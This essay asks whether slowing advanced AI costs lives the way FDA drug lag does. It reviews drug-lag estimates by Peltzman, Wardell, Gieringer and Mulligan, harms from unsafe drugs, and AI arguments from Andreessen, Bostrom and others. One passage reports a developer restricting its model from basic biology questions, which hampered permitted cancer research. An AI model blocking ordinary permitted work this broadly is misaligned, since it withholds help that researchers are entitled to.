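# Does delaying advanced AI cost lives the way slow drug approval does?

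## The claim that delay costs lives, and the two errors it weighs

Drug lag is the delay that slow or strict approval adds before useful medicines reach patients. Since the 1970s, physicians and economists in the United States have argued that this lag kills people, because some patients die during the delay. More recently, some technologists and philosophers have made the same kind of argument about artificial intelligence (AI). They expect advanced AI to speed up medicine so much that slowing AI down must lead to deaths, even if nobody can ever identify the victims. Their opponents answer that advanced AI might itself kill a great many people, perhaps everyone, and that time spent making it safer also saves lives.

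### From two disasters to "drug lag"

A company must apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and get its approval before selling a drug it has developed in the United States (Dabrowska and Thaul, 2018, *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*).

Congress built up this power in two main steps, each after a disaster. In 1937 a Tennessee firm sold a new antibacterial drug in liquid form, Elixir Sulfanilamide, without testing the solvent, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. The elixir killed 107 people, many of them children, according to FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*. A bill to reform the drug laws had already stalled in Congress. FDA's *Part II*, the chapter of the agency's history on the 1938 law, credits the public outcry with getting the bill passed, and Franklin Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. From then on a manufacturer had to show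 that a drug was safe before selling it, but if the agency did not object within sixty days, the drug could go on sale.

The second disaster happened mostly outside the United States. Thalidomide was a sedative widely prescribed for morning sickness, and Canada and twenty European and African countries had already approved it when the American application reached Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer. *50 Years Ago*, Clarke's article for the agency's anniversary of the 1962 law, recounts how Kelsey judged the safety data incomplete and kept refusing approval despite pressure from the company. In 1961, reports from Europe began to link the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of children. The FDA counts 17 such births in the United States. Both houses of Congress then unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. The amendments require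 manufacturers to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, with evidence from well-controlled clinical studies, and they bar its sale until the FDA approves it.

There is an oddity in this history which critics of the FDA have never let go of. Thalidomide was a failure of safety, and the old safety rules had largely kept it out of the country. Congress responded by adding a test of effectiveness. Henninger, in *Drug Lag*, an encyclopedia article by a journalist who wrote many editorials against the agency's slowness, says that the phrase "drug lag" entered the language not long afterwards. (The new test is not pointless on safety grounds, since a useless drug does harm when a patient takes it instead of one that works. But it does take years.)

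The pharmacologist William Wardell made the first well-known measurement of the lag in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), which compared the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. Among drugs that reached both countries at different dates, about twice as many came to Britain first. A year later, the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that effective new drugs had reached the American market at a rate of 43 a year in the decade before the amendments and 16 a year in the decade after. Neither comparison counts deaths, so estimating the lives lost to late or missing drugs requires further assumptions, and the estimates are only as good as those assumptions.

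By the 1980s patients were making the argument themselves. On 12 October 1988 AIDS activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters, chanting "No more deaths!", and Henninger credits such pressure for the agency's very fast approval of the AIDS drug AZT, despite its toxicity. Most people who die for lack of a drug have no such movement behind them, and they and their doctors may never learn that the drug exists. In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, the George Mason University economist Alex Tabarrok wrote that when the agency turns down a good drug, people die but the bodies lie in "an invisible graveyard". He used the phrase again during the Covid-19 pandemic in Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* (2021), writing that the wait for rapid home tests had finally let ordinary people see what a few libertarians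 had been pointing out for years.

### Harmful release and harmful delay

Underneath the image is a plain piece of decision theory. Somebody has to decide whether to let a product out before knowing for certain what it will do, and can go wrong in two ways. A harmful release lets out a product that does net harm. A harmful delay holds back a product that would have done net good. Whatever people would have gained from having the product sooner is a forgone benefit. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, an essay on a website critical of the agency, sets the possibilities out in a grid much like this one:

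| | Product would do net good | Product would do net harm |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Right decision | Harmful release |
| Held back | Harmful delay | Right decision |

The regulator picks the row without being sure of the column. A stricter standard moves more products into the bottom row, good and bad alike, so reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose 100 drugs come up for review, of which 60 would do net good and 40 net harm. A lenient standard passes 90% of the good drugs and 20% of the harmful ones, which results in 6 harmful delays and 8 harmful releases. A stricter standard passes 75% of the good drugs and 5% of the harmful ones, which results in 15 harmful delays and 2 harmful releases. The stricter standard therefore prevents six harmful releases but adds nine harmful delays. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many people each error kills, which the grid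 doesn't show.

Regulators can sometimes reduce one error without increasing the other. A larger trial distinguishes good drugs from bad ones more reliably, so it can reduce both errors, but it usually takes longer, and patients can't get any of the 60 good drugs in the meantime. According to the same essay, the 1990s reforms under which drug companies began paying fees towards the cost of review sped up approvals without raising the share of approved drugs that later had to be withdrawn. So it is sometimes possible to move faster without accepting more harm, or to improve safety without taking longer. Once regulators have made all such improvements, they can reduce one error only by increasing the other.

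Statisticians call harmful release a type I error and harmful delay a type II error, at least in discussions of drug approval. The plain names are safer because the numbers are easy to reverse. A column in The Patriot Post (2018) reverses them while making an argument very close to Tabarrok's.

Critics of the FDA add that harmful releases get noticed and corrected, because the victims are visible and the drug can be withdrawn, while a harmful delay can go on for years without anyone complaining. This argument is reasonable for most drugs but much less obvious for AI. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, sees the same history as a success story. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky holds up the 1938 law as a model and asks how anyone is supposed to recall software after its release. Javorsky still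 concedes much of the critics' case, writing that regulators get no reward for taking risks and that their falling tolerance for risk has made new drugs more expensive and rarer.

### The same claim about AI

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the claim most bluntly in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published on 16 October 2023. He writes that AI can save lives "if we let it", a passage quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). In the lines that drew most attention, quoted in Fortune (2023), he asserts that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths an AI could have prevented, had it not been blocked, are "a form of murder".

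The first of these two claims is about numbers, and we can try to check it. The second also needs the moral premise that anyone who slows down a rescue is on a par with a killer, and few people would apply that premise to a drug reviewer who asked for another trial in good faith. A commentary in Fortune (2023) the next day also questioned whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine, and whether the argument had counted the lives that AI might end.

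The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did a lot to spread concern about dangerous AI, has made a much more careful version of the argument. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is about the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans across cognitive tasks) and of superintelligence, which would far exceed humans. Without superintelligence, he writes, "170,000 people die every day of disease, aging, and other tragedies". He answers the slogan that if anyone builds such an AI everyone dies by saying it is equally true that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Opponents often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to a dangerous operation on a heart patient, who may die in surgery but will certainly die of the disease without it.

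At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year from all causes. That is an upper limit on the deaths a year's delay could cause, reached only if AI prevented every death as soon as it arrived. Bostrom also accepts that waiting can be worthwhile when it makes the launch safer. In his models, the best policy is often to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

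*Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives* (Newton, 2026) applies the claim to tools that hospitals already use. Mika Newton, who runs a company that assembles patients' medical records, wrote the commentary for the trade magazine Medical Economics in November 2026, replying on behalf of patients to several technology executives who had called for a slowdown two months earlier. Researchers at Johns Hopkins ran an AI warning system for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, in five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. Among flagged patients, sepsis deaths were 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI support, and AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers with no increase in false alarms.

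This evidence is better than Andreessen's or Bostrom's, but it supports a narrower claim. The sepsis figure comes from comparing patients whose clinicians responded quickly with patients whose clinicians did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The Swedish result counts cancers found, and some of those women would have lived anyway. More importantly, neither tool is the kind of AI that the executives were worried about. Newton sees this and asks anyone who means only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to say so and write an exemption for medicine. With that exemption, most of Newton's examples would no longer count against a slowdown.

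Some of the people with most to gain from faster medicine reject the claim. Emma Pierson is a computer scientist who works on AI in medicine and carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. A few weeks after having her ovaries removed, she wrote *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, which The Atlantic published in June 2026. Pierson doubts that AI will cure cancer soon. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and coding, which allow unlimited practice and instant checking, but cancer data are finite and come from experiments and trials that can't be rushed. She also writes that she would cheer if curing cancer were the only result, but the effects of powerful AI reach far beyond medicine, and she thinks institutions are nowhere near ready for them.

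That last remark suggests the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Pierson accepts that delay could cost lives, conceivably her own, but she expects less benefit and more danger than the advocates do. Her willingness to wait carries weight because she would bear some of the risk herself, but it does not commit another patient, who may have only months left.

Javorsky goes further, saying in the Center for Humane Technology podcast episode *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026) that the race to superintelligence is itself what keeps patients waiting. The host, Tristan Harris, mentions the "invisible graveyard" by name. Companies are putting more than $540 billion into the race in 2026, while the US National Cancer Institute's annual budget is $7.2 billion. The comparison somewhat overstates her case because it omits drug companies' research spending, and investors who gave up on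 data centres might not fund oncology instead. But if even a small part of the money did go to cancer research, a slowdown would benefit patients as well as harm them.

### Three policies that go by the name of delay

People on both sides say "delay" or "pause" for policies that have rather little in common.

One policy is to train new models more slowly. A familiar example is the six-month pause on larger systems that the Future of Life Institute proposed in its open letter of March 2023. Under such a pause, the sepsis alarm and the mammogram reader keep working, and patients lose only what the next models would have added. Those models do not exist yet, so nobody can test them, and both their benefits and their dangers are forecasts. The official length of the pause (the nominal delay) may also differ from how much later the benefits or dangers actually arrive (the effective delay), for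 instance if research continues during the pause. The closest parallel in medicine is the fall in new drugs that Peltzman measured, where part of the loss is drugs that companies never developed.

A developer or a government can instead hold back a model that is already finished. This is much closer to drug lag, because the product exists, testers can examine it, and people could start using it right away. In a case the Atlantic essay describes, Anthropic feared that its model Fable 5 could help people make biological weapons, and at first blocked it from answering most basic biology questions. The company called the block temporary, but while it lasted the model was less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. The developer has to find a restriction that stops people from using the model to make weapons without stopping cancer researchers from using it, a problem drug reviewers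 seldom face in quite this form.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it with present methods, call for a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. (Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait.) A one-year delay can cause no more than about one year's worth of preventable deaths, but a halt that outlasts everyone now alive deprives each of them of all the extra life that AI would have given them. The reply that everyone dies if nobody builds it is therefore a serious objection to a permanent halt but a very weak one to a six-month pause. Likewise, a good argument for a six-month pause is not enough to justify a sixty-year one.

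Someone who wants to judge the claim for any one of these policies therefore has a series of questions to answer:

1. How do economists calculate the number of people who died because good drugs came late, and how far can one trust the figures?
2. How many people did strict approval save by keeping unsafe drugs off the market?
3. How many deaths would a delay of advanced AI cause, once one counts only those that AI would really have prevented?
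4. How much danger would the delay remove, and does that depend on what people do with the time?
5. How should one compare deaths that recur every year with a catastrophe that can happen only once?
6. If some delay is worth its cost, how long should it last?
7. Do the lives of people not yet born count, and who has agreed to run the risk?
8. Does whoever makes the decision have reasons of their own to lean towards delay, or towards release?
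9. Which parts of the reasoning about drugs still hold when the product is AI?

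## Calculating the lives lost to slow drug approval

Nobody can directly count the deaths caused by slow drug approval. A death certificate lists a stroke or a heart attack as the cause but doesn't mention a drug that might have prevented it, so economists have to estimate what would have happened if good drugs had come sooner. The arithmetic is simple, since if a drug saves 1,000 lives a year and arrives a year late, 1,000 people die because of the delay. The hard part is estimating how many lives the drug actually saves and how much sooner patients would have been taking it.

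The sum also leaves out drugs that never arrive because the cost of testing led a company to give up on them. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, an essay critical of the agency, treats these as a separate loss. Economists can name the drugs that arrived late, but not the ones that never arrived. When Peltzman estimated the loss from these missing drugs, he had to measure it in dollars rather than lives.

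### Peltzman and the missing drugs

Peltzman's 1973 paper measured the decline in new chemical entities, which are compounds that nobody has sold as drugs before. Most of the decline came quickly. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, counts 233 introduced in the United States in 1957–61, 93 in 1962–66 and 76 in 1967–71. To find out how much of the decline came from the 1962 amendments, Peltzman had to forecast how many new drugs companies would have introduced without them.

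Peltzman assumed that companies bring out more new drugs, after a lag, when demand for medicine grows. He measured demand using indicators including the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors' services. He fitted the relationship to data from 1948 to 1962, then used it to forecast later years. According to Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, the forecast was about 41 new drugs a year, while the actual number was about 16. The difference of 25 a year, or about 60%, is Peltzman's estimate of the law's effect.

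He then had to value drugs that did not exist. Economists do this with consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay for something and its price. Suppose a new drug costs $10 a month. A patient who would have paid $50 gains $40, one who would have paid $12 gains $2, and one who would have paid only $8 doesn't buy it. The drug's consumer surplus is the sum of all the buyers' gains, which they lose if the drug never comes out. On a graph of how much people buy at each price (a demand curve), the surplus is the area under the curve and above the price. Peltzman estimated demand curves for new drugs as a group, before and after 1962, and treated the decrease in that area as the cost of the amendments.

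*The Politics of Policy Analysis*, by the political scientist Seidman, lists the resulting losses and gains. Consumers lost $300–400 million a year from the smaller flow of drugs and information, and roughly another $50 million from weaker competition. They gained about $100 million a year by wasting less money on drugs that did not work. The net loss was $250–350 million a year, which Peltzman compared to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

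The benefit of $100 million looks small, given that Congress passed the amendments largely to get rid of useless drugs. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors, sales of new drugs would have dropped as doctors learned the truth. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference. He also looked at expert ratings, which, according to Grabowski and colleagues, suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective both before and after 1962. If that is right, most of the missing drugs would have been of some use.

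It is much less clear that the amendments explain the whole gap. Peltzman's gap of 25 drugs a year also includes the effects of anything other than demand that changed after 1962. Grabowski and colleagues list several such changes. Researchers may have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s. Advances in toxicology were making drug testing more expensive whatever the law required. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and companies, and the economist Stanley Lebergott thought the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen even if the FDA had done nothing. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, adds that the decline began some months before the amendments took effect, and that other countries had a similar one.

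Comparing the United States with Britain helps separate these causes, because British drug companies had the same science and went through the same scare but faced looser rules. Mulligan reports Peltzman's finding that new drugs in the United States fell by 54% relative to Britain. Grabowski and colleagues made a more formal comparison of new drugs per dollar of research, with British industry as the control group. Over the 1960s, this measure fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. So a good part of the decline had nothing to do with American law, but the amendments may still have roughly doubled the cost of a new drug.

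Both comparisons suggest that American rules cut the flow of new drugs by about half. A halving would mean 32 new drugs a year without the amendments instead of Peltzman's 41, and a gap of 16 instead of 25. The true gap may be larger, since Britain was also tightening its rules in these years. A later study by Steven Wiggins, which Gieringer cites, used only data from the 1970s and again found a reduction of 60%. Peltzman probably overstated the effect, but not by a huge amount.

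The other main objection is that sales are a poor measure of health. Seidman describes Senate hearings in 1973 at which Senator Gaylord Nelson asked Peltzman whether he really thought that market demand settled a drug's scientific value. Peltzman said no, but that if a drug was truly an advance, "somebody ought to be buying it". This reply is fair but limited, because the doctor chooses the drug without paying for it, and the patient can seldom judge it. Gieringer disliked the amendments as much as Peltzman did, but agrees with the critics on this point, noting that worthless and even harmful patent medicines used to be extremely lucrative. Valuing health in money can also produce odd rankings. Peltzman put the benefits of tranquillizers, measured in hospital days saved, above those of the tuberculosis drugs and polio vaccines together, and left out the costs of addiction.

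There is decent evidence of a loss, but no way to convert a 5–10% tax into a number of deaths. When Peltzman did estimate deaths, he used a group of drugs whose effects were known. He calculated that if the tuberculosis drugs of the 1940s and early 1950s had arrived two years later, 13,000 more Americans would have died.

### Wardell's comparison with Britain, and timolol

Wardell worked with named drugs from the start. When Britain got a drug before the United States, its lead averaged 2.8 years. But of the 82 drugs in his survey that both countries had by the end of 1971, 25 had reached the United States first, by an average of 2.4 years.

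Wardell also estimated how many deaths a safer sleeping pill could have prevented. For about five years, British doctors had an approved benzodiazepine sleeping pill, which is much safer in overdose than barbiturates, and American doctors did not. Over a period of that length, at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning by sedatives and sleeping pills. In New Zealand, where a government poisons centre recommended benzodiazepine sleeping pills, they had taken a third of the market. Wardell inferred that a third of the American deaths, about 1,200, could have been prevented. This assumes American doctors would have switched as readily as those in New Zealand, with the same official encouragement.

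At first the FDA denied that the United States lacked any valuable drug. Its officials testified at Nelson's hearings that American doctors could treat every treatable condition as safely and effectively as doctors anywhere, at least with drugs "known to be safe and effective". Seidman observes that this is nearly a tautology, because the FDA regarded a drug as known to be safe and effective only when the evidence satisfied the agency. In 1974 Richard Crout, the director of the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, withdrew the claim. He accepted that some foreign drugs offered modest gains, and called any lag in important drugs "an inevitable result of the standards set by our laws".

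A list of missing drugs can also mislead in the other direction. Critics often included practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain that later turned out to have side effects, which led to about 1,000 injury claims.

Practolol was a beta blocker, one of a family of drugs that ease the load on the heart, and another member of the family, timolol, became the standard example of death by delay. In 1981 a published study showed that timolol prevented deaths from second heart attacks. The FDA approved it for that use seven months later, in November, and estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. Gieringer multiplies:

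- 6,500 × 7/12 ≈ 3,800 deaths (which he rounds up to 4,000)
- 10,000 × 7/12 ≈ 5,800 deaths

*Deadly Overcaution*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the same logic when it asks: if a drug will start saving lives tomorrow, how many people died yesterday waiting for the agency to act?

The answer depends heavily on when "yesterday" begins. Wardell had pointed to clinical evidence from as early as 1974 that beta blockers could prevent second heart attacks. Counting from then, the delay is seven years instead of seven months, and Gieringer gets 45,000 to 70,000 deaths. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* says the FDA's own figure was up to 17,000 lives a year, and puts the total at as many as 100,000. Henninger's article on Econlib reports an estimate of at least ten thousand lives a year. It also says that beta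 blockers reached Americans only in 1976, nine years after Europeans, but propranolol, the first of them, had been on sale in the United States since 1968.

One episode has therefore produced estimates from about 4,000 deaths to 100,000. The low figures are much better founded. By the spring of 1981 a study had shown the benefit, and only the FDA's review remained. In 1974 the results were encouraging, but animal tests had raised an unresolved worry that beta blockers might cause tumours. Critics can reasonably say that a small, uncertain risk of cancer was worth taking for patients at high risk of another heart attack. But some of the seven years between 1974 and 1981 presumably went into producing the evidence that settled the matter, and a faster FDA would not have saved that time.

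Even the seven-month figure should be reduced to account for off-label use, in which doctors legally prescribe a drug for purposes other than the one the FDA approved. Tabarrok points out in *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing* that the FDA does not regulate every use of drugs. A cardiologist who read the timolol study in 1981 could have prescribed propranolol for the same purpose the next day, and any patient who benefited must be subtracted from the total. Gieringer replies that doctors are usually reluctant to prescribe for unapproved uses, and that nobody had proved propranolol would work as timolol did. It is hard to say how much difference off-label prescribing made. Seidman, writing four years before the timolol decision, found little evidence on how much the lack of official instructions deterred doctors.

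Slow uptake doesn't necessarily reduce the number of lives lost to a late approval, even though few patients would have been taking timolol in its first seven months. If use of a drug builds up over five years, and a late approval shifts the whole build-up seven months later, patients still lose the equivalent of seven months at full use, although the extra deaths are spread over several years. Slow uptake reduces the toll only if something other than approval largely determines when patients start taking the drug, which makes the effective delay shorter than the official one. This distinction matters a great deal for the best-known national estimate.

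### Gieringer's national total

Dale Gieringer, a policy consultant at Stanford who wanted to replace compulsory approval with warnings on labels, published his estimate in the journal of the libertarian Cato Institute. He used national death statistics rather than following single drugs. He took eleven diseases for which drugs seemed to have contributed to medical progress between 1950 and 1977, and judged how much of the fall in each death rate was due to drugs. Deaths from stroke, for example, fell from 136 per 100,000 people in 1960 to 84 in 1977, a drop of 52, and he attributed 20 to 33 of that drop to drugs.

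Over all eleven diseases, drugs had by 1977 cut the yearly death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Spread the reduction evenly over 27 years. 50 ÷ 27 ≈ 1.85 and 102 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.78, so each year of progress took a further 1.85 to 3.78 deaths per 100,000 off the death rate.
2. Apply this to a population of about 200 million. It comes to roughly 3,700 to 7,600 lives.
3. Now imagine that every new drug arrives one year late. In any given year the country is one step behind where it would have been, and 3,700 to 7,600 more people die. Over a decade that makes 37,000 to 76,000.

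Tuberculosis may not belong in the calculation, because the breakthrough drugs came out in 1947, before the period begins. Leaving it out lowers the reduction to 43–88 per 100,000 and the result to 32,000–65,000 lives lost per decade for each year of delay.

The last step is to multiply by the length of the delay. After the reforms of the early 1980s, reported average approval times for important new drugs ranged from 8 to 19 months.

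| Length of delay | Lives per decade, without tuberculosis | Lives per decade, with tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 21,000–43,000 | 25,000–51,000 |
| 12 months | 32,000–65,000 | 37,000–76,000 |
| 19 months | 51,000–103,000 | 59,000–120,000 |

Gieringer's range of 21,000 to 120,000 lives per decade spans the lowest and highest numbers in this table. Anyone who quotes only the upper end is accepting the longer delay and the more generous estimate of what drugs achieved, and including the doubtful disease.

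The weakest input is the share of each decline that Gieringer credits to drugs. He calls these shares "best guess" estimates, based on his reading of the statistics and on talks with medical experts, some of whom declined to give exact numbers. He could at least check the estimate for stroke. People with high blood pressure suffered about 85% of strokes, and drugs cut their risk by a factor of three or four, so treating all of them would prevent about 60% of stroke deaths. (He writes 80%, but his later results imply 60%.) Surveys suggested that 25% to 40% of these patients had got their blood pressure under control since 1960. Multiplying these percentages by 60% gives a 15–24% fall in stroke deaths, very close to the 20 to 33 out of 136 that he had assumed.

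High blood pressure and stroke account for 39 to 72 of the 50 to 102 deaths per 100,000, or about three quarters of the total. The first drugs for high blood pressure appeared in the 1950s, but the same surveys show that only 11.9% of patients had the condition under control in 1960–62. The share rose to 45% or more after a national education campaign in the early 1970s. If the campaign, rather than the drugs' availability, determined how soon patients got their blood pressure under control, approving the drugs a year earlier would have saved far fewer people than the calculation implies. Gieringer concedes that his assumption may therefore overstate the deaths caused by delay. He adds that the FDA was partly to blame for the slow uptake, because for many years it approved the drugs only for severe cases and did not let companies mention any other use.

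If the date of approval had made no difference to blood pressure and stroke, only the other diseases would count, and they contribute 11 to 30 deaths per 100,000. The same steps would then give about 8,000 to 22,000 lives lost per decade for each year of delay, instead of 37,000 to 76,000. That is surely too low, since nobody can take a drug before it exists. The true number is probably somewhere in between, but we can't determine where from the national statistics.

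The total also assumes that later drugs saved lives at the same rate as earlier ones. Most of the gains came from drugs that the FDA approved before 1962, when it was still quick. The total therefore estimates how many lives a delay would take under that assumption, and is not a count of people whom the FDA's delays killed between 1950 and 1977. Gieringer also treats the entire review as avoidable, though even a very good regulator needs some time. An alternative is to use the gap between countries. A study by Congress's auditors found approval times 6 to 18 months shorter in four out of five foreign countries, which happens to give a fairly similar range of 16,000 to 114,000. But the FDA may not be responsible for all of that gap. *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that the auditors traced the lag to several causes, and that some of the remedies lay with the drug companies.

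Gieringer's estimate also omits some possible harms of delay. He leaves out cancer drugs, to which the National Cancer Institute attributed 11,000 to 46,000 cures a year, because he thought most of these came from better use of old drugs. He also leaves out people who survive a stroke or polio but are disabled by it, and Peltzman's missing drugs. Overall, it seems reasonable to conclude that thousands of American lives are lost for each year in which important drugs are late, and tens of thousands per decade is plausible. The evidence does not support a more exact estimate. A judgment of the FDA would also have to count the people whom strict approval saved from unsafe drugs.

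### Newer and larger estimates

In 2021 Mulligan, an economist at the University of Chicago, revisited Peltzman's question using cases where no one has to guess what the missing drug would have done. One case is generic drugs, which are copies of medicines that doctors have used for years. Approving generics slowly does little to protect patients from useless drugs and mostly keeps prices up. In 2015 the median wait for approval was 42 months. From 2017 the FDA gave priority to drugs with few competitors, and approvals rose from 54 a month to 73. Mulligan estimates that the growth in generic competition between 2012 and 2020 was worth about 1% of what the drugs had earned under patent. By his account, Peltzman had found a loss of about 8% of industry revenue. Both estimates are in money rather than lives.

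His other case is the Covid-19 vaccines, and there he does count deaths. He takes 500,000 American deaths a year and a vaccine that prevents 90% of them. A six-month delay then costs 500,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 225,000 lives. He values each at $2.1 million, for a total of $0.47 trillion. The usual American figure would be nearly five times higher, but the people who died of Covid had on average only about 4 years of healthy life left, against 19 for the general population. (Most totals in this debate make no such adjustment, and count a death at 85 the same as a death at 25.)

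Mulligan also uses a second method, which accounts for vaccinated people going out more and so running more risk. Under this method, the vaccine reduces deaths by between a third and two thirds, saving 83,000 to 168,000 lives over six months. However, the total cost is higher, at $0.7–2 trillion, because it includes the work, schooling and ordinary life that people give up while they wait.

These numbers are easier to defend than Gieringer's because the disease, the product and its effectiveness were all known. But the six months is an illustrative figure that readers can scale up or down, not a measurement of how long the FDA took. And a vaccine in the middle of a pandemic is about as valuable as a drug can be, so it is a poor guide to the harm done by delaying an ordinary one.

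Other estimates are much larger. According to one, 102 million people worldwide died between 1962 and 2024 while waiting for drugs that regulators later approved, with a range of 37 million to 214 million. That estimate is based on a delay of 8.2 years, the average time between showing that a drug is safe and getting it approved as effective.

Gieringer's own rates give a similar total. Multiplying 3,700 to 7,600 American lives a year for each year of delay by 8.2 years of delay, and by the 62 years from 1962 to 2024, gives 1.9 to 3.9 million Americans. World population averaged roughly 5.5 billion over the period, about 27 times Gieringer's 200 million, so the worldwide figure is roughly 50 to 105 million. The total is so large because the delay and the period are longer and the population is larger. It isn't evidence that drugs save far more lives than Gieringer thought.

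Each of these multiplications needs the same checks as before. Using 8.2 years counts the effectiveness trials as pure delay, although doctors learn from those trials which drugs to prescribe. Grabowski and colleagues report that by the early 1970s fewer than one in ten compounds that entered human trials became products, so patients who skipped the wait would have been choosing among many failures. Applying an American delay to the whole world also seems to conflict with Wardell's finding that Britain often did not wait for the United States. And if Americans took more than a decade to make good use of blood pressure drugs already in pharmacies, people in poorer countries would hardly have had every new medicine in the year it passed its safety tests. If the true delay averaged one year instead of 8.2, the same arithmetic would give 6 to 13 million deaths worldwide.

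## Weighing those lives against the harm from unsafe drugs

Strict approval also keeps some dangerous drugs away from patients. The people it saves are as hard to identify as those who die because a drug was delayed. A mother whose doctor could never prescribe thalidomide, for example, does not know that her child escaped harm. Counting the people saved requires estimating how many drug disasters would have happened under looser rules and how many people each would have harmed.

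### Disasters that happened elsewhere

Gieringer based this estimate on a list of the new-drug accidents anywhere in the world that killed or disabled at least 100 people between 1950 and 1980. Most other developed countries had looser rules than the United States for much of that time, so he used the gap between their casualties and America's as a rough measure of the harm the FDA's strictness had prevented.

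Three accidents account for most of the harm, and all three happened mainly outside the United States.

| Drug | Where and when | Casualties | At the same rate in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide (sedative) | Worldwide, 1960–61 | Over 10,000 babies with birth defects | 10,000–19,000 |
| Isoproterenol (concentrated asthma inhaler) | Britain and elsewhere, 1962–69 | 3,500 deaths of children | About 8,000 deaths |
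| Clioquinol (diarrhoea drug) | Japan, 1956–70 | About 11,000 people with nerve damage | About 22,000 |

The lower figure for American thalidomide casualties assumes the worldwide rate of birth defects. The upper figure is Peltzman's worst case, based on the rate in West Germany.

The accidents on the list caused about 5,100 deaths and 18,000 disabling injuries over thirty years, including about 1,000 deaths and 1,000 injuries in the United States. Gieringer calculates that if Americans had suffered at the rate of other developed countries, there would have been another 1,000 deaths and 8,000 injuries. That is 9,000 casualties in three decades, or 3,000 a decade. In his final estimate, he credits the FDA with averting more, 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case. Those figures roughly match a thalidomide disaster every twenty years, with 10,000 or 19,000 victims each time.

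Gieringer estimates that delay loses 21,000 to 120,000 lives a decade, so even 10,000 casualties from unsafe drugs is less than half his low estimate. But a casualty is not necessarily a death, and the two groups of victims differ greatly in age. Thalidomide injured babies, while about three quarters of the deaths Gieringer attributes to delay were from high blood pressure and stroke, which mostly kill older people. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each injured baby loses the equivalent of 30 years of healthy life and each patient who dies waiting loses 10. Strict approval then saves 150,000 to 300,000 life-years a decade and loses 210,000 to 1.2 million. Delay still looks worse than unsafe drugs over most of the range, but the two estimates now overlap.

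It is also doubtful that testing deserves much of the credit. Of the three big disasters, the FDA actively averted only thalidomide, and Gieringer thinks that was largely luck. When researchers later gave the drug to animals, 13 of 22 experiments failed to reveal the problem, including experiments on the most commonly used laboratory species. If the FDA had asked for more animal tests, they might well have missed it too. American children were protected because the FDA had not yet approved the drug when the reports arrived from Europe. If every country had waited in the same way, there would have been no reports, so part of the benefit of American caution depended on people elsewhere taking the drug first.

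Testing before release would have missed several of the other dangers too. Children died from isoproterenol because they overused their inhalers at home, and doctors never saw this overuse in a clinic. The side effects of practolol, the British heart drug, came to light only after 250,000 patient-years of use. The antibiotic chloramphenicol killed one patient in every 25,000 to 50,000, and a company normally enrols only about a tenth of that number in its trials. Clioquinol is a better case for strict review because doctors already suspected that it was toxic, and Gieringer thinks an American-style review could have prevented the outbreak in Japan.

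His list has another weakness, which works in the opposite direction, because it includes only the accidents that somebody noticed. Doctors noticed thalidomide because babies with severely deformed limbs are so rare. A drug that causes extra heart attacks among people at an age when heart attacks are common could kill far more patients before anyone was sure the drug was to blame.

### The user-fee laws and the case of Vioxx

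Drug companies began paying review fees to the FDA under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which Congress renewed in 1997 and again later. The fee for a full application was $100,000 in 1993. In return, the FDA had to review 90% of the most urgent applications within six months and 90% of the others within a year. The laws are a good test of the tradeoff between speed and safety because they made review faster without changing what companies had to prove.

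Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated both sides. A working version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), explains the method more fully. They used approval times for 662 new drugs, which were falling by about 2% a year before the two laws, 9–10% a year after the first, and about 5% a year after the second. From this they estimated when each drug would have arrived without the laws. For the 284 drugs with sales figures, they estimated that starting sales earlier was worth $14–31 billion to patients and companies combined. Dividing by $100,000 per life-year gives the headline gain of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years.

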